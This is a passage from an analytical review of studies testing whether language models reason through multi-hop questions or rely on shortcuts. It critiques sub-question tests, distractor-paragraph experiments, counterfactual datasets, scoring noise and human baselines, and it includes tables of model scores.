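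The figure of 17.5 is best read as a minimum, because a model might join the facts when it has both but fall back on matching answer types when it has only one. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently when given only part of the text. They also proposed a stricter test, in which the model sees complete and incomplete versions of the text and must tell them apart for its answer to count. A model that connects facts should detect that one is missing. When they trained XLNet specifically to succeed by disconnected reasoning, it scored 59.8 F1 on the original test but only 40.7 on the stricter one.

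### Asking for the parts

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether systems that answer two-hop questions can also answer the sub-questions. They used a program to split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions, and had people check and correct the results. They then tested three leading fine-tuned systems, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA.

In one example, a model was asked what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. It correctly answered "1999", but when asked to name the film, it answered *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film in the supplied paragraphs, instead of *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues think the model found the year by matching the band's name, which appears near "1999" in the text.

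Scored by exact match, the three systems got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. Exact match rejects "1986 to 2013" if the stored answer is "from 1986 to 2013", so Tang and colleagues also used a more lenient rule, under which the failure rates fell to between 38% and 49%.

Their breakdown of the results also shows that success on the whole question was more closely linked to the second sub-question than to the first, which asks for the bridge entity. Under the lenient rule, the systems got the first sub-question right for 68% to 73% of the questions they answered correctly and 56% to 66% of those they got wrong. For the second sub-question, the figures were 74% to 86% and 25% to 31%. We would expect this pattern from systems that go straight to the last hop. However, some of the link is automatic because the second sub-question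 has the same stored answer as the whole question, so a scoring mistake on one is likely to recur on the other.

A more charitable explanation for some of the failures is that the systems had trained on two-hop questions, so a single-hop question was an unfamiliar kind of input. This unfamiliarity could be what Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary factor.

### The same tests on Llama-2-13B

Bhuiya and colleagues repeated both tests on Llama-2-13B, a 2023 language model that they prompted with worked examples rather than fine-tuned. They used the same 1,000 questions as Tang and colleagues and counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.5. The model got the whole question and both parts right in 41.4% of cases. In 10.7% it got the whole question right but at least one part wrong, and in 25% it got both parts right but the whole question wrong. In the remaining 22.9%, it got the whole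 question and at least one part wrong.

The model therefore answered 52.1% of the whole questions correctly, and about a fifth of those answers (10.7 out of 52.1) are suspect. It answered both parts correctly in 66.4% of cases but still failed the whole question in about 38% of those (25 out of 66.4). The table gives the same calculations for the older systems under the lenient rule, which is closer to Bhuiya and colleagues' threshold.

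| Model | Correct answers with a failed part | Wrong answers with both parts right | Failures on the whole when both parts were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 49% | 15% | 10% |
| DecompRC | 38% | 17% | 8% |
| CogQA | 39% | 14% | 10% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21% | 52% | 38% |

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that Llama-2-13B takes some shortcuts, though far fewer than the fine-tuned systems. The last column seems at least as important, because it shows that the fine-tuned systems rarely failed a question whose parts they could answer, whereas Llama-2-13B often did. Its main weakness on this test was combining the facts, a failure that Press and colleagues had already named the compositionality gap. The model doesn't have to combine them when it answers the sub-questions, because the second one already names the bridge entity, *End of Days*.

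In the removal test, Llama-2-13B scored 68.7 F1 with all the paragraphs and 44.2 without the bridging one, a relative drop of 36%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the two scores come from sets of different sizes (4,174 and 5,000 examples), and because the same model's F1 with full text was only 42.7 on the sub-question set and 50.8 in another baseline test. Against those scores, 44.2 would be a small drop or none. The model still answered many questions correctly without the bridging paragraph, which Bhuiya and colleagues take as evidence that it uses shortcuts.

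### Shortcut or recall

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because deleting a paragraph doesn't delete the fact from the model's memory. If Llama-2-13B has already learned that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer, it can answer without the *Kiss and Tell* entry by recalling the first hop and finding the second in the text. It would then have joined two facts, but the removal test would count this as a shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their test would "unfairly penalize" a model that did this. The problem was smaller for the models of the time than for later ones.

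The *UHF* and "Hancock County" examples from Yun and colleagues show how hard it is to tell shortcuts from recall. The model had no text for the *UHF* question, so its answer must have come from memory. The "Hancock County" question was about a man called Mark Dismore. The supplied paragraph didn't mention him, and the model said the question of his birthplace was unanswerable.

Yun and colleagues read the Dismore case as type matching: the question asks for a county and the paragraph mentions one. This is probably right, but the reply to the sub-question doesn't prove it. They instructed models to answer only from the supplied text, so "unanswerable" is the correct reply about Dismore's birthplace even from a model that has memorized it. A model might follow the instruction on the simple question and still use memorized facts on the harder one. A removal test would count both the *UHF* and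 Dismore answers as correct answers that survived the removal.

Inventing the facts can keep models from answering from memory. When Yun and colleagues replaced the real entities with fictional ones and withheld the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.7 F1, so recall was useless. *MemoReason* (2026) also used documents with fictitious facts and found that models gave the real answer from memory on only 1.0% to 3.2% of reasoning questions. Models seldom answer from memory when the text contradicts it, but recall may be more common in removal tests, which take information out of the text without contradicting what the model remembers.

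Another remedy is to discard questions that a model can answer with a gold document missing, then test the model on the rest. Meng and colleagues applied this filter, which catches both shortcuts and recall, to the 1,000 questions from Tang and colleagues and 2,417 from MuSiQue. Only 1,312 questions, or 38%, remained.

They then translated the documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the two facts could be in different languages, and ran a sub-question test on the HotpotQA questions. With everything in English, Google's Gemma-3-27B failed at least one part in 12% of the questions it answered correctly. With documents in other languages, it failed only the first part in up to 33% of the questions it answered correctly, with the highest rate for questions in Chinese. The filter had already removed questions that the model could answer without the first document, which counts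 against the usual interpretation that such answers come from shortcuts that skip it.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the model was using the bridging document by deleting words from the text and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The bridging document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. In most of the suspect cases, its share was higher than in cases where the model had answered everything correctly. Adding documents on topics similar to the bridging one also hurt the model's performance more than adding unrelated ones. So the model was apparently using the bridging document even though it couldn't name the bridge when asked.

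This weakens the main assumption of the sub-question test. Failing a sub-question shows that the model can't state the intermediate fact on request, but the fact may still have influenced its answer to the full question. The deletion results are also inconclusive, since a document can make an answer more probable just by making its topic more prominent.

### How much of the failure is noise

A sub-question test also depends on grading three answers correctly for each question. With a threshold of 0.5 F1, "Chief of Staff" counts as a correct answer to the Temple question because it scores 0.67 against "Chief of Protocol". The lenient rule that Tang and colleagues used accepts any answer that scores above 0.8, but it would reject this one because an answer that scores between 0.6 and 0.8 must contain the stored answer or be contained in it.

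The sub-questions can be ambiguous too. "What government position was held by Shirley Temple?" has at least three true answers, because Temple was Chief of Protocol and twice an ambassador. A model could answer "Chief of Protocol" to the whole question and "ambassador to Ghana" to the sub-question, and the test would count this as a shortcut. Some sub-questions are also badly worded, such as one that Bhuiya and colleagues reprint: "Which arena the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games?"

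Scoring noise alone could produce some of these failure rates. Suppose a model always joins the facts and answers every part correctly, but the scoring wrongly rejects a share *e* of its answers to sub-questions, independently of one another. At least one of the two sub-answers will then be marked wrong for 1 − (1 − *e*)² of its correct answers. That is 21% if *e* is 0.11, which matches the figure for Llama-2-13B, and 12% if *e* is 0.06, which matches the figure for Gemma in English. The real errors are surely a mixture, and the noise would have to be much worse to explain the 38% to 49% for the fine-tuned systems.

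Results from newer models suggest that the noise is considerable. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave models MuSiQue's sub-questions together with the paragraphs. GPT-5 scored 85 F1 at picking out the paragraphs that supported each step but only 47 on the answers, while the older Llama-3.1-70B scored 63 on the answers. Liu and colleagues treat this as a weakness in answering individual steps, but it seems more likely that GPT-5 found the facts and worded them differently from the dataset.

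The same problem affects cases where models solve the steps but fail the whole task. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), this happened in 33% to 48% of groups of related maths problems. GPT-5.5 reviewed these cases and attributed 22% to 29% of them to errors in grading or format. The remaining cases, 24% to 37% of the groups, appear to be failures to combine the steps.

Meng and colleagues report a similarly puzzling result. They took questions that Gemma had failed despite answering both parts correctly, and led it through the parts before asking for the final answer. Average F1 rose from 7.2 to 39.8. This is a large gain, but the score is still oddly low, given that the answer to the second part is also the final answer and Gemma only had to repeat it. One reason may be that Gemma often answered in the wrong language when the question was in Arabic, Chinese or Russian.

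### Newer models without supplied text

Sub-question tests also work in the recall setting, where there is no paragraph to remove. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. They asked each question directly, then asked its parts one at a time, inserting the model's earlier answers into later parts. Another model judged whether two answers meant the same thing, which avoids most of the problems with scoring by word overlap.

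Asking the sub-questions separately helped the weaker models a great deal. Qwen2.5-72B went from 31.7% to 61.0% on Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, so it could evidently recall many facts that it had failed to combine. GPT-5.1 gained only 2.4 points there, and on MuSiQue it fell from 53.9% to 46.1%, perhaps because a sub-question on its own can lose context that makes its meaning clear. GPT-5.1 could also reason before it replied, so its direct answers weren't necessarily produced in one step.

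Madhwal and colleagues also compared models' direct answers with their step-by-step answers. On at least one dataset, fewer than 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct direct answers were suspect by this measure, meaning that they didn't match its step-by-step answer. Agreement between the two doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model that has memorised an answer may also know the separate facts.

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, made the same comparison on twelve models and found that models whose two answers agreed more often were more accurate. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.94 on each of four datasets. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning sign when the right answer is unknown. Agreement is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer, because two correct answers to the same question will agree however the model found them.

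*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. It has 967 four-hop multiple-choice questions, each with at least one hop that involves a calculation, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when models answered all four parts correctly, they got the whole question right only about 60% of the time without writing out their reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Writing out their reasoning raised this by 21.9 points. It didn't help when models had three of the four parts wrong, which fits the idea that written reasoning helps models combine facts they already know but can't supply missing ones.

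## The 2024 experiment with plausible but wrong reasoning paths

In their main experiment, Bhuiya and colleagues added plausible distractors instead of removing text. They designed it after finding that the paragraphs added in an older test had no effect on the language models they tried.

### Word-matching paragraphs

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found word-matching shortcuts in 26 of the 50 HotpotQA bridge questions they sampled. One question is what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and only one of the supplied paragraphs mentions an IFFHS vote that year. They thought the Temple question was harder to answer this way, because "What government position" gives a model few words to match.

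Their method, AddDoc, adds altered copies of the paragraph that contains the answer. One question asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. In the copy, a program replaced "Mumbai" with "Delhi", a word that appears in similar contexts. That change alone would have given the question a second valid answer, so the program also replaced the company's name with the title of a random Wikipedia article. The new paragraph described "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company with its headquarters in Delhi. Nothing connects this company to Warrier, so Mumbai is still the only right answer, but a model that just looks for a company's headquarters will now find two.

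Jiang and Bansal trained a small network on HotpotQA, then tested it with four fake paragraphs added for each gold paragraph that contained the answer. Its exact match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7. When a right answer became wrong, the new answer included text from a fake paragraph 96.3% of the time. The score fell less, from 43.1 to 34.0, for a version also trained to mark the sentences supporting its answer.

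Bhuiya and colleagues ran 2,000 of these altered questions on three prompted models and found no drop in performance. Llama-2-13B's F1 score rose from 50.3 to 51.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 53.9 to 54.6, while Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0. They conclude that language models don't depend on simple word overlap the way the older networks did.

The result has other possible explanations. The Valencia Street Circuit is a racetrack in Spain, so a model trained on much of the web may well treat it as an unlikely technology company. The model may also have memorized where Tata has its headquarters. The scoring could also hide some failures. "World's Best Defender" shares two of its three words with the right answer, so a model that gives this fake answer still gets an F1 of 0.67. Jiang and Bansal reported exact match for this reason, but they saw the same overall pattern in F1,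 so the overlap probably isn't hiding a large drop.

### Building a false path

Bhuiya and colleagues wanted fakes that formed a believable route to a wrong answer. They began with the two-hop questions that Tang and colleagues had already split into sub-questions. One of these asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team from Maine, played their home games. The gold paragraphs name the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée and give it 3,677 seats. The method has five steps:

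1. Split the question. The first sub-question asks which arena the team used for its home games, and the second asks how many people the Androscoggin Bank Colisée can seat.
2. Find the main entity, the thing that a sub-question asks for. A program that parses the grammar looks for the noun tied to the question word, which in the first sub-question is "arena". This word stays as it is, so the false path will lead to another arena.
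3. Change a detail. The program looks for words that modify the other nouns and finds "home" in "home games". It replaces "home" with "playoff". Bhuiya and colleagues change modifiers because changing the nouns themselves often produced nonsense.
4. Write the false path. GPT-4 receives the altered first sub-question, along with the second one with the arena's name blanked out. It invents an answer to the first, Maple Leaf Arena, and writes a paragraph in the style of Wikipedia about the team's playoff games there. It then puts that name into the second sub-question, invents a capacity of 4,500, and writes another paragraph about the arena.
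5. Swap the paragraphs. The two fakes replace two of the non-gold paragraphs, so the total stays at ten.

The third step chooses a new detail differently for names and ordinary words. If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type, such as a person or a city. If it is an ordinary word like "home", the language model RoBERTa suggests ten words that could fill the gap, and each suggestion must pass three filters. The similarity between the new wording and the original question must be below 0.991, where 1 means identical, and the similarity between the new word and the old one must be below 0.4. These two filters remove changes that barely alter the meaning. The third removes very unlikely wording, to which RoBERTa assigns a probability of 0.001 or less.

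Bhuiya and colleagues generated 547 instances by changing names and 132 by changing other words. They read a random 100 of the name-change instances and found no fake paragraphs that contradicted the gold ones, which is good evidence that such errors are rare. If 3% of the instances had been faulty, a sample of 100 would have missed them all about one time in twenty. The researchers read all 132 of the other instances and discarded 13. The fake paragraphs averaged 81 words, compared with 96 for the originals, so they didn't give the models more text to process.

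A question about video games is a clearer example than the arena question, because hockey teams play some of their playoff games at home and a reader could take the Maple Leaf Arena for a second home arena. The video game question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The gold paragraphs lead to *Spy Hunter* and a remake by Adam Dawes. The first fake paragraph describes *Road Blaster*, a 1983 combat game by Atari, and the second describes a 2003 remake of it by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields". The second fake alone gives a reader no reason to reject that answer. To reject it, the reader must notice from the first fake that *Road Blaster* came from the wrong company, or work out from the gold paragraphs that the question is about *Spy Hunter*.

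### What happened to the scores

Bhuiya and colleagues tested four language models this way, and asked them to write out the sub-questions and answer each one before giving a final answer. The first worked example in the prompt was the Temple question. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned Longformer, an older kind of model designed for long texts, on HotpotQA's training questions.

The table gives F1 scores without and with the fakes, followed by the drop in F1 points under different conditions. "Linked" fakes come from the same altered pair of sub-questions and form a complete false chain. "Unlinked" fakes come from different pairs, half from first sub-questions and half from second ones. In the last column, every fake comes from a second sub-question. (A few drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores because of rounding.)

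| Model | F1 without fakes | F1 with fakes | Overall drop | Two fakes | Four fakes | Linked | Unlinked | Second sub-question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 21.4 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 35.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
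| Longformer (fine-tuned) | 82.1 | 62.2 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 34.4 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

Every model did worse with the fakes, and four fakes lowered scores more than two did. The overall relative drop for the prompted models was between 21% and 32%. The abstract's larger figure, a relative decrease of "up to 45%", matches GPT-3.5's fall from 78.5 to 43.1 with four fakes.

Small differences between the columns don't mean much, because the columns cover different questions. Even without any fakes, GPT-3.5 scored 80.1 on the unlinked group's questions and 75.3 on the linked group's.

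Bhuiya and colleagues also compared questions with changed names to questions with other changed words. They found a significant difference only for Llama-2-13B, which did worse when names had changed. However, the two groups may be mislabelled. For all five models, the overall score is so close to the score for other words that those questions must make up about 85% of the total, but according to the paper's counts, about 80% of the questions should have changed names.

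Because of the cost, Bhuiya and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 250 examples, all with linked fakes. Its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fakes and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, relative drops of 8% and 15%. GPT-4 did much better than the other models, but Bhuiya and colleagues still find the drop remarkable because GPT-4 had written the fakes itself. The drop seems less surprising given that GPT-4 had the altered question in front of it when it wrote the fakes, but later had to detect the altered detail among ten paragraphs without being told that anything had changed.

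They also tried two prompting techniques on the Llama models. With self-consistency, a model writes several chains of thought for the same question, and the most common final answer is taken as its response. This raised the score with fakes present from 20.4 to 23.9 for Llama-2-13B and from 34.4 to 36.0 for Llama-2-70B. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information raised the smaller model's score by 1.1 points and lowered the larger one's by 4.6.

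Self-consistency brought only a small gain and left most of the errors in place, so the models were probably making the same mistake repeatedly. If they had usually noticed the detail and slipped only now and then, a vote over several attempts should have removed most of the errors. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information failed because a paragraph about the team's playoff arena looks relevant, and a model can't dismiss it until it has noticed that the question is about home games.

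### Whether the models followed the false path

Bhuiya and colleagues argue that these questions are hard because the false chains are complete, but the evidence is mixed. On average, linked fakes lowered the four prompted models' scores by 18.9 points and unlinked fakes by 15.5. Much of that gap comes from Llama-2-13B, the weakest of the four. For the other three, the average drops are 20.2 and 18.3, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with unlinked fakes. A complete chain therefore seems to make the questions harder for most models, but most of the drop occurs even without one.

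The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Fakes built only from second sub-questions caused between 64% and 79% of the overall drop in the prompted models. For the arena question, these would be paragraphs about the capacity of two invented arenas, with no mention of the Maineiacs playing in either. A model that had identified the arena in question would have no reason to choose them.

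A model that follows a complete false chain may still have joined two facts, though the wrong ones. That can't explain why a model would pick the capacity of an arena with no connection to the team. The simplest distractors are therefore the experiment's best evidence of shortcuts, even though they lowered performance less than the false chains did.

They aren't conclusive, because GPT-4 saw both sub-questions when it wrote each pair of paragraphs. It may sometimes have mentioned the team in the paragraph about the arena's size, and that fake paragraph would then contain a false chain of its own.

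Adding fakes for the first sub-question lowered the prompted models' scores by another 4 to 8 points. GPT-3.5's score fell the most, although it did no worse with complete chains than with unlinked fakes. A fake first hop may be enough to cause errors by itself. If GPT-3.5 picked the Maple Leaf Arena as the team's arena and no paragraph gave that arena's size, it would have had to guess or give no answer. That would be another failure to check a detail, not evidence of a shortcut.

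Unlike the prompted models, the fine-tuned Longformer lost more points with fake paragraphs for the second sub-question only (23.7) than with the usual mixture (19.9). Those fakes look most like the paragraph with the answer, so we would expect this result from a model that matches words and answer types. The contrast is some of the better evidence that prompted models process text differently from fine-tuned ones.

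The models' written reasoning could have settled much of this, because the prompt made each model name the arena before giving its capacity. A researcher could check whether a model that answered "4,500" had first written "Maple Leaf Arena". Jiang and Bansal did a similar check by counting how many wrong answers came from their fake documents. Bhuiya and colleagues report only scores for the final answers, so we don't know how many of the mistakes followed the false path.

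The answers that stayed correct are also hard to interpret. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *REALHOP* that lower accuracy with distractors doesn't show that a model's remaining correct answers depend on every hop.

### What a subtle cue could be

Bhuiya and colleagues don't say exactly what subtler cue they think language models use, but their results narrow it down.

The models may be relying on plausibility, since word overlap alone doesn't explain the drop. An AddDoc fake is nearly a copy of the paragraph with the answer, so it shares most of the same words, but it had no effect on the three language models tested on it. The fakes for the second sub-question also compete with the answer paragraph and have no link to the head entity, yet they lowered every model's score. The most obvious difference is that GPT-4 wrote coherent articles about things that could exist, while AddDoc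 turned a racetrack into a technology company. A model might be matching answer types with the help of world knowledge, accepting a believable passage on the right topic that contains the right type of answer without checking further.

The models may also have preferred the passage that answered most directly. The gold paragraph describes the Colisée as "a 4,000-capacity (3,677 seated) multi-purpose arena", so the reader has to choose between two numbers. In the fake, the Maple Leaf Arena "can accommodate an impressive number of 4,500 spectators". GPT-4 wrote each fake to answer a particular sub-question, whereas Wikipedia editors wrote the gold paragraphs without that question in mind. Bhuiya and colleagues compared the lengths of the two kinds of paragraph but not how easy it was to find an answer in them. GPT-4 could rewrite the gold paragraphs in the same style to test this. If the drop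 became much smaller, directness would explain a large part of it.

The link between the fake paragraphs could also be a cue. Both fakes in a chain mention the Maple Leaf Arena, and a model could take the shared name as a sign that they belong together, then check only loosely whether the first one fits the question. This would explain why linked fakes hurt performance most in three of the four prompted models, and it fits Bhuiya and colleagues' point that AddDoc paragraphs share no names with the others.

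The three cues have different implications for competence. If a model relies on plausibility or directness, it often skips the first hop. If it relies on shared names, it takes both hops but follows the wrong chain when a detail is slightly off. The experiment shows that the models of 2023 and 2024 read such texts unreliably, but not how much each cue contributed.

### How well people did

Bhuiya and colleagues gave five people with at least some college education the same sample of 49 multiple-choice questions to test whether the fake paragraphs had made the questions unfair. For each question, participants saw the relevant lines from the gold and fake paragraphs, and they could also report that the two sources contradicted each other.

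The study is fairly good evidence that the questions still had one right answer. At most two of the five people reported a contradiction in any question. Two did so for five questions, and when Bhuiya and colleagues reread those five, they found a real contradiction in one.

Bhuiya and colleagues go further and conclude that the fakes "are not an issue for humans". The scores don't support this very well, since participants got only 70.6% of the questions right on average. Some of the misses may not have been wrong choices, because anyone who reported a contradiction automatically got the question wrong. Still, some participants said finding the answer was sometimes "a bit tricky".

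The paper puts more weight on a combined score of 84.6%, which is based on a vote. A question earned a full point if most of the five people answered it correctly, and half a point in some cases where only two did. Bhuiya and colleagues prefer this score because it smooths out individual misreadings. But individual misreadings are exactly what the experiment counts against the models. A vote also raises the score automatically. If five people each have a 70.6% chance of being right, independently of one another, most of them will be right on 84.5% of the questions. The combined score is therefore about what we would expect from five readers who each make quite a lot of mistakes. (A third score, 95.9%, counts a question as correct if even one of the five got it right.)

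The format also made the task easier for the participants than for the models. The researchers had already picked out the relevant lines, so the participants didn't have to search ten paragraphs. The answer options were the right answer, the two invented answers from the false path, and the titles of the gold articles. For the arena question, that would mean two numbers and several names. Anyone who noticed the words "how many" in the question could rule out the names and would have an even chance of guessing correctly.

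Bhuiya and colleagues say that their combined score and their third score are close to human results on the original HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues reported 91.4 F1 for human answers there, and 98.8 when they took the best score for each question. These figures are hard to compare with the new ones because Yang and colleagues scored one worker's written answers by word overlap with other people's answers, while the 84.6% comes from a vote on multiple-choice questions.

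The main problem with the human study is that its participants never answered the questions without the fakes. The models' results measure how far scores dropped between two conditions, but the human study has only one, so it can't show whether people's scores dropped too. The participants might have scored 72% without the fakes, or 95%.

An older experiment on single-hop questions shows how the missing comparison could have been made. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to paragraphs from SQuAD and tested people both with and without it, so they could show that it affected people much less than models. With one randomly chosen sentence, human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2, while the average for four models of the time fell from about 76 to 43. In a harsher version, which scored each question by its worst result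 over up to five different sentences, human F1 fell to 79.5. Jia and Liang attributed much of this larger drop to ordinary human error, since five attempts give people more chances to make a mistake.

Bhuiya and colleagues' study gives no reason to think that a typical person would have made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 on the same task with the fake reasoning paths. GPT-4 scored between 77 and 80 F1 with all ten paragraphs to read. The average participant answered 70.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, with the useful lines already picked out. The two scales are different, so these results don't show that GPT-4 read better than people did.

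## Distractor and counterfactual tests on later models

Bhuiya and colleagues asked about real things, so a model could sometimes ignore the fake paragraphs and answer from memory. Researchers have since given newer models harder tests, some built on invented facts that no model could have memorised. *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a forerunner of these tests, EUREQA, in which a model must identify an unnamed entity by following its links to other entities, while familiar associations point to the wrong answer.

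### Invented facts with a false chain at every hop

For their dataset CRiT-QA, Yun and colleagues rebuilt MuSiQue's questions around invented facts and surrounded each correct chain with false ones. A language model did the rewriting in five steps:

1. Write out the chain of facts behind a question, with a subject, a relation and an object for each hop.
2. Replace every object with an invented one, and carry it forward as the subject of the next hop. The question and the relations stay the same.
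3. Rewrite the gold paragraphs to fit the invented chain.
4. Write one false chain for each hop. It leaves the correct chain at that hop and continues to a wrong answer. Each false object has the same type as the one it replaces (a person for a person, a date for a date), but the relation has a different meaning.
5. Write a short paragraph for each false hop and add it to the rewritten gold paragraphs. MuSiQue's own distractors are left out.

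For the question of who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, the rewritten paragraphs might say that Larkmoor Pictures distributed it and that Edda Voss founded Larkmoor. One false chain could lead from the film to a company that advertised it, and then to a person who bought that company. The other could lead from Larkmoor to someone who once chaired it. A model that looks for any person connected with a film company then has three candidates, and remembering the real distributor does not help it.

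Yun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the supplied text. The table gives F1 scores for the three strongest model families and for the four small open models.

| Model | Original MuSiQue | CRiT-QA | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.7 | 49.0 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 48.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 36.5 |
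| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 31.3 | 35.6 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.5 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 31.4 | 17.8 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 9.1 |

These models lost between 24% and 47% of their MuSiQue score. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that current models are bad at multi-hop reasoning. But when they tested two of the models with the changes added one at a time, most of the loss came from the invented facts.

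| Supplied text | Gemini 2.5 Pro (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real gold paragraphs | 73.99 | 47.36 |
| Gold paragraphs rewritten with invented facts | 62.02 | 31.18 |
| Invented facts plus false chains | 57.33 | 25.20 |

The invented facts cost Gemini 12.0 points and the false chains another 4.7. For Qwen, the losses were 16.2 and 6.0.

Gemini's final score here, 57.33, should match its 53.89 in the main results, and Yun and colleagues don't explain why it doesn't. The lower figure is more likely to be right. Gemini scored below 57.33 on two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions, so no average of those scores could reach it. MuSiQue's development set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions, and weighting Gemini's scores by those numbers gives 53.9. (Qwen has a smaller mismatch, since its scores by hop average 23.7 and not 25.2.) If 53.89 is correct, the false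 chains lowered Gemini's score by 8.1 points, a smaller drop than the invented facts caused.

### Why invented facts cost so much

Yun and colleagues think models find it hard to set aside the real facts they have memorised. If so, many of the wrong answers should be the real-world ones, such as Mike Medavoy for the *UHF* question, but Yun and colleagues don't report how many were. Models in *MemoReason* rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so memorised facts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

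A simpler possibility is that memory had raised the scores on real facts. A model that misreads a paragraph about a real film company may still name its founder from memory. Memory can't help with invented facts, so the score falls even if the model never confuses the two versions. Yun and colleagues also tested Gemini without any text, but they scored its responses against the invented answers, so the test doesn't show how many of the real answers Gemini could give from memory.

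Some of the rewritten questions may also be faulty. The language model had to change every relevant name in the gold paragraphs while keeping the chain intact. Yun and colleagues report no human check of its output. If the model missed one link, the question would have no answer in the text.

Inventing the head entity as well would help separate these explanations. If both the film and its distributor were fictional, the model could not answer from memory, and nothing it remembered would contradict the text. A large drop would then have to come from losing the help of memory or from faulty rewriting, and human readers could check the rewritten text for faults.

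The effect of the false chains is more direct evidence about shortcuts, and for Gemini it is modest. Gemini lost 8% or 13% of its score, depending on which final figure is right, and Qwen lost 19%. GPT-4's relative drops with Bhuiya and colleagues' distractors were of similar size. Some of Gemini's loss could come from having more to read rather than from misleading content, because the condition without false chains contained only gold paragraphs and Yun and colleagues didn't test adding harmless ones.

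### Longer chains and strict scoring

Every model did worst on four-hop questions, but these also have the most distractors. A two-hop question has up to three false hops, a three-hop question up to six, and a four-hop question up to ten. The results by hop count therefore can't separate the effect of a longer chain from the effect of more distractors.

Gemini's score fell surprisingly little, from an exact match on 44.9% of two-hop questions to 40.7% of four-hop questions. If it made independent errors at each hop, its two-hop score would imply a success rate of about 67% per hop and 20% over four hops. Llama-3-8B came much closer to this pattern, with 20.9% on two hops and 7.4% on four, where the same calculation predicts 4.4%.

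So Gemini probably lost many of its points for a reason that has little to do with the number of hops, possibly strict scoring. Even when given only the real gold paragraphs, it scored just 59.1 in exact match and 74.0 in F1, which is low for a strong model.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) give direct evidence in *The First Drop of Ink* that string matching rejects many correct answers. They reviewed 200 HotpotQA answers that they had scored by checking whether each contained the stored answer. The check had rejected 36 correct answers (18%), for reasons such as "3" in place of "three". Exact match is even stricter. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue without added distractors, and it scored 87.3. Their measure can allow several attempts, so the gap between 87.3 and 74.0 isn't all due to scoring. Wrong stored answers in MuSiQue may also lower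 the highest possible score, but neither Yun and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues counted them.

Gemini may also sometimes have answered the last hop without working through the earlier ones. The instructions for CRiT-QA tell the language model to use a different relation in each false hop. If it did, only one paragraph in the *UHF* example would mention someone founding a company, and Gemini could find Edda Voss without knowing who distributed the film. This shortcut would work as well on a chain of any length. Deleting the paragraph for the first hop would test for it.

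### A much larger drop for the same model

Lee and colleagues found that Gemini was far easier to mislead. They took eleven existing tests, including MuSiQue, and added a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative" to each question. A hard negative is a misleading text written by a language model that was given the question. They kept 2,766 examples per condition and tested seven models, all of which reason at length before they answer. The table gives their MuSiQue scores.

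| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
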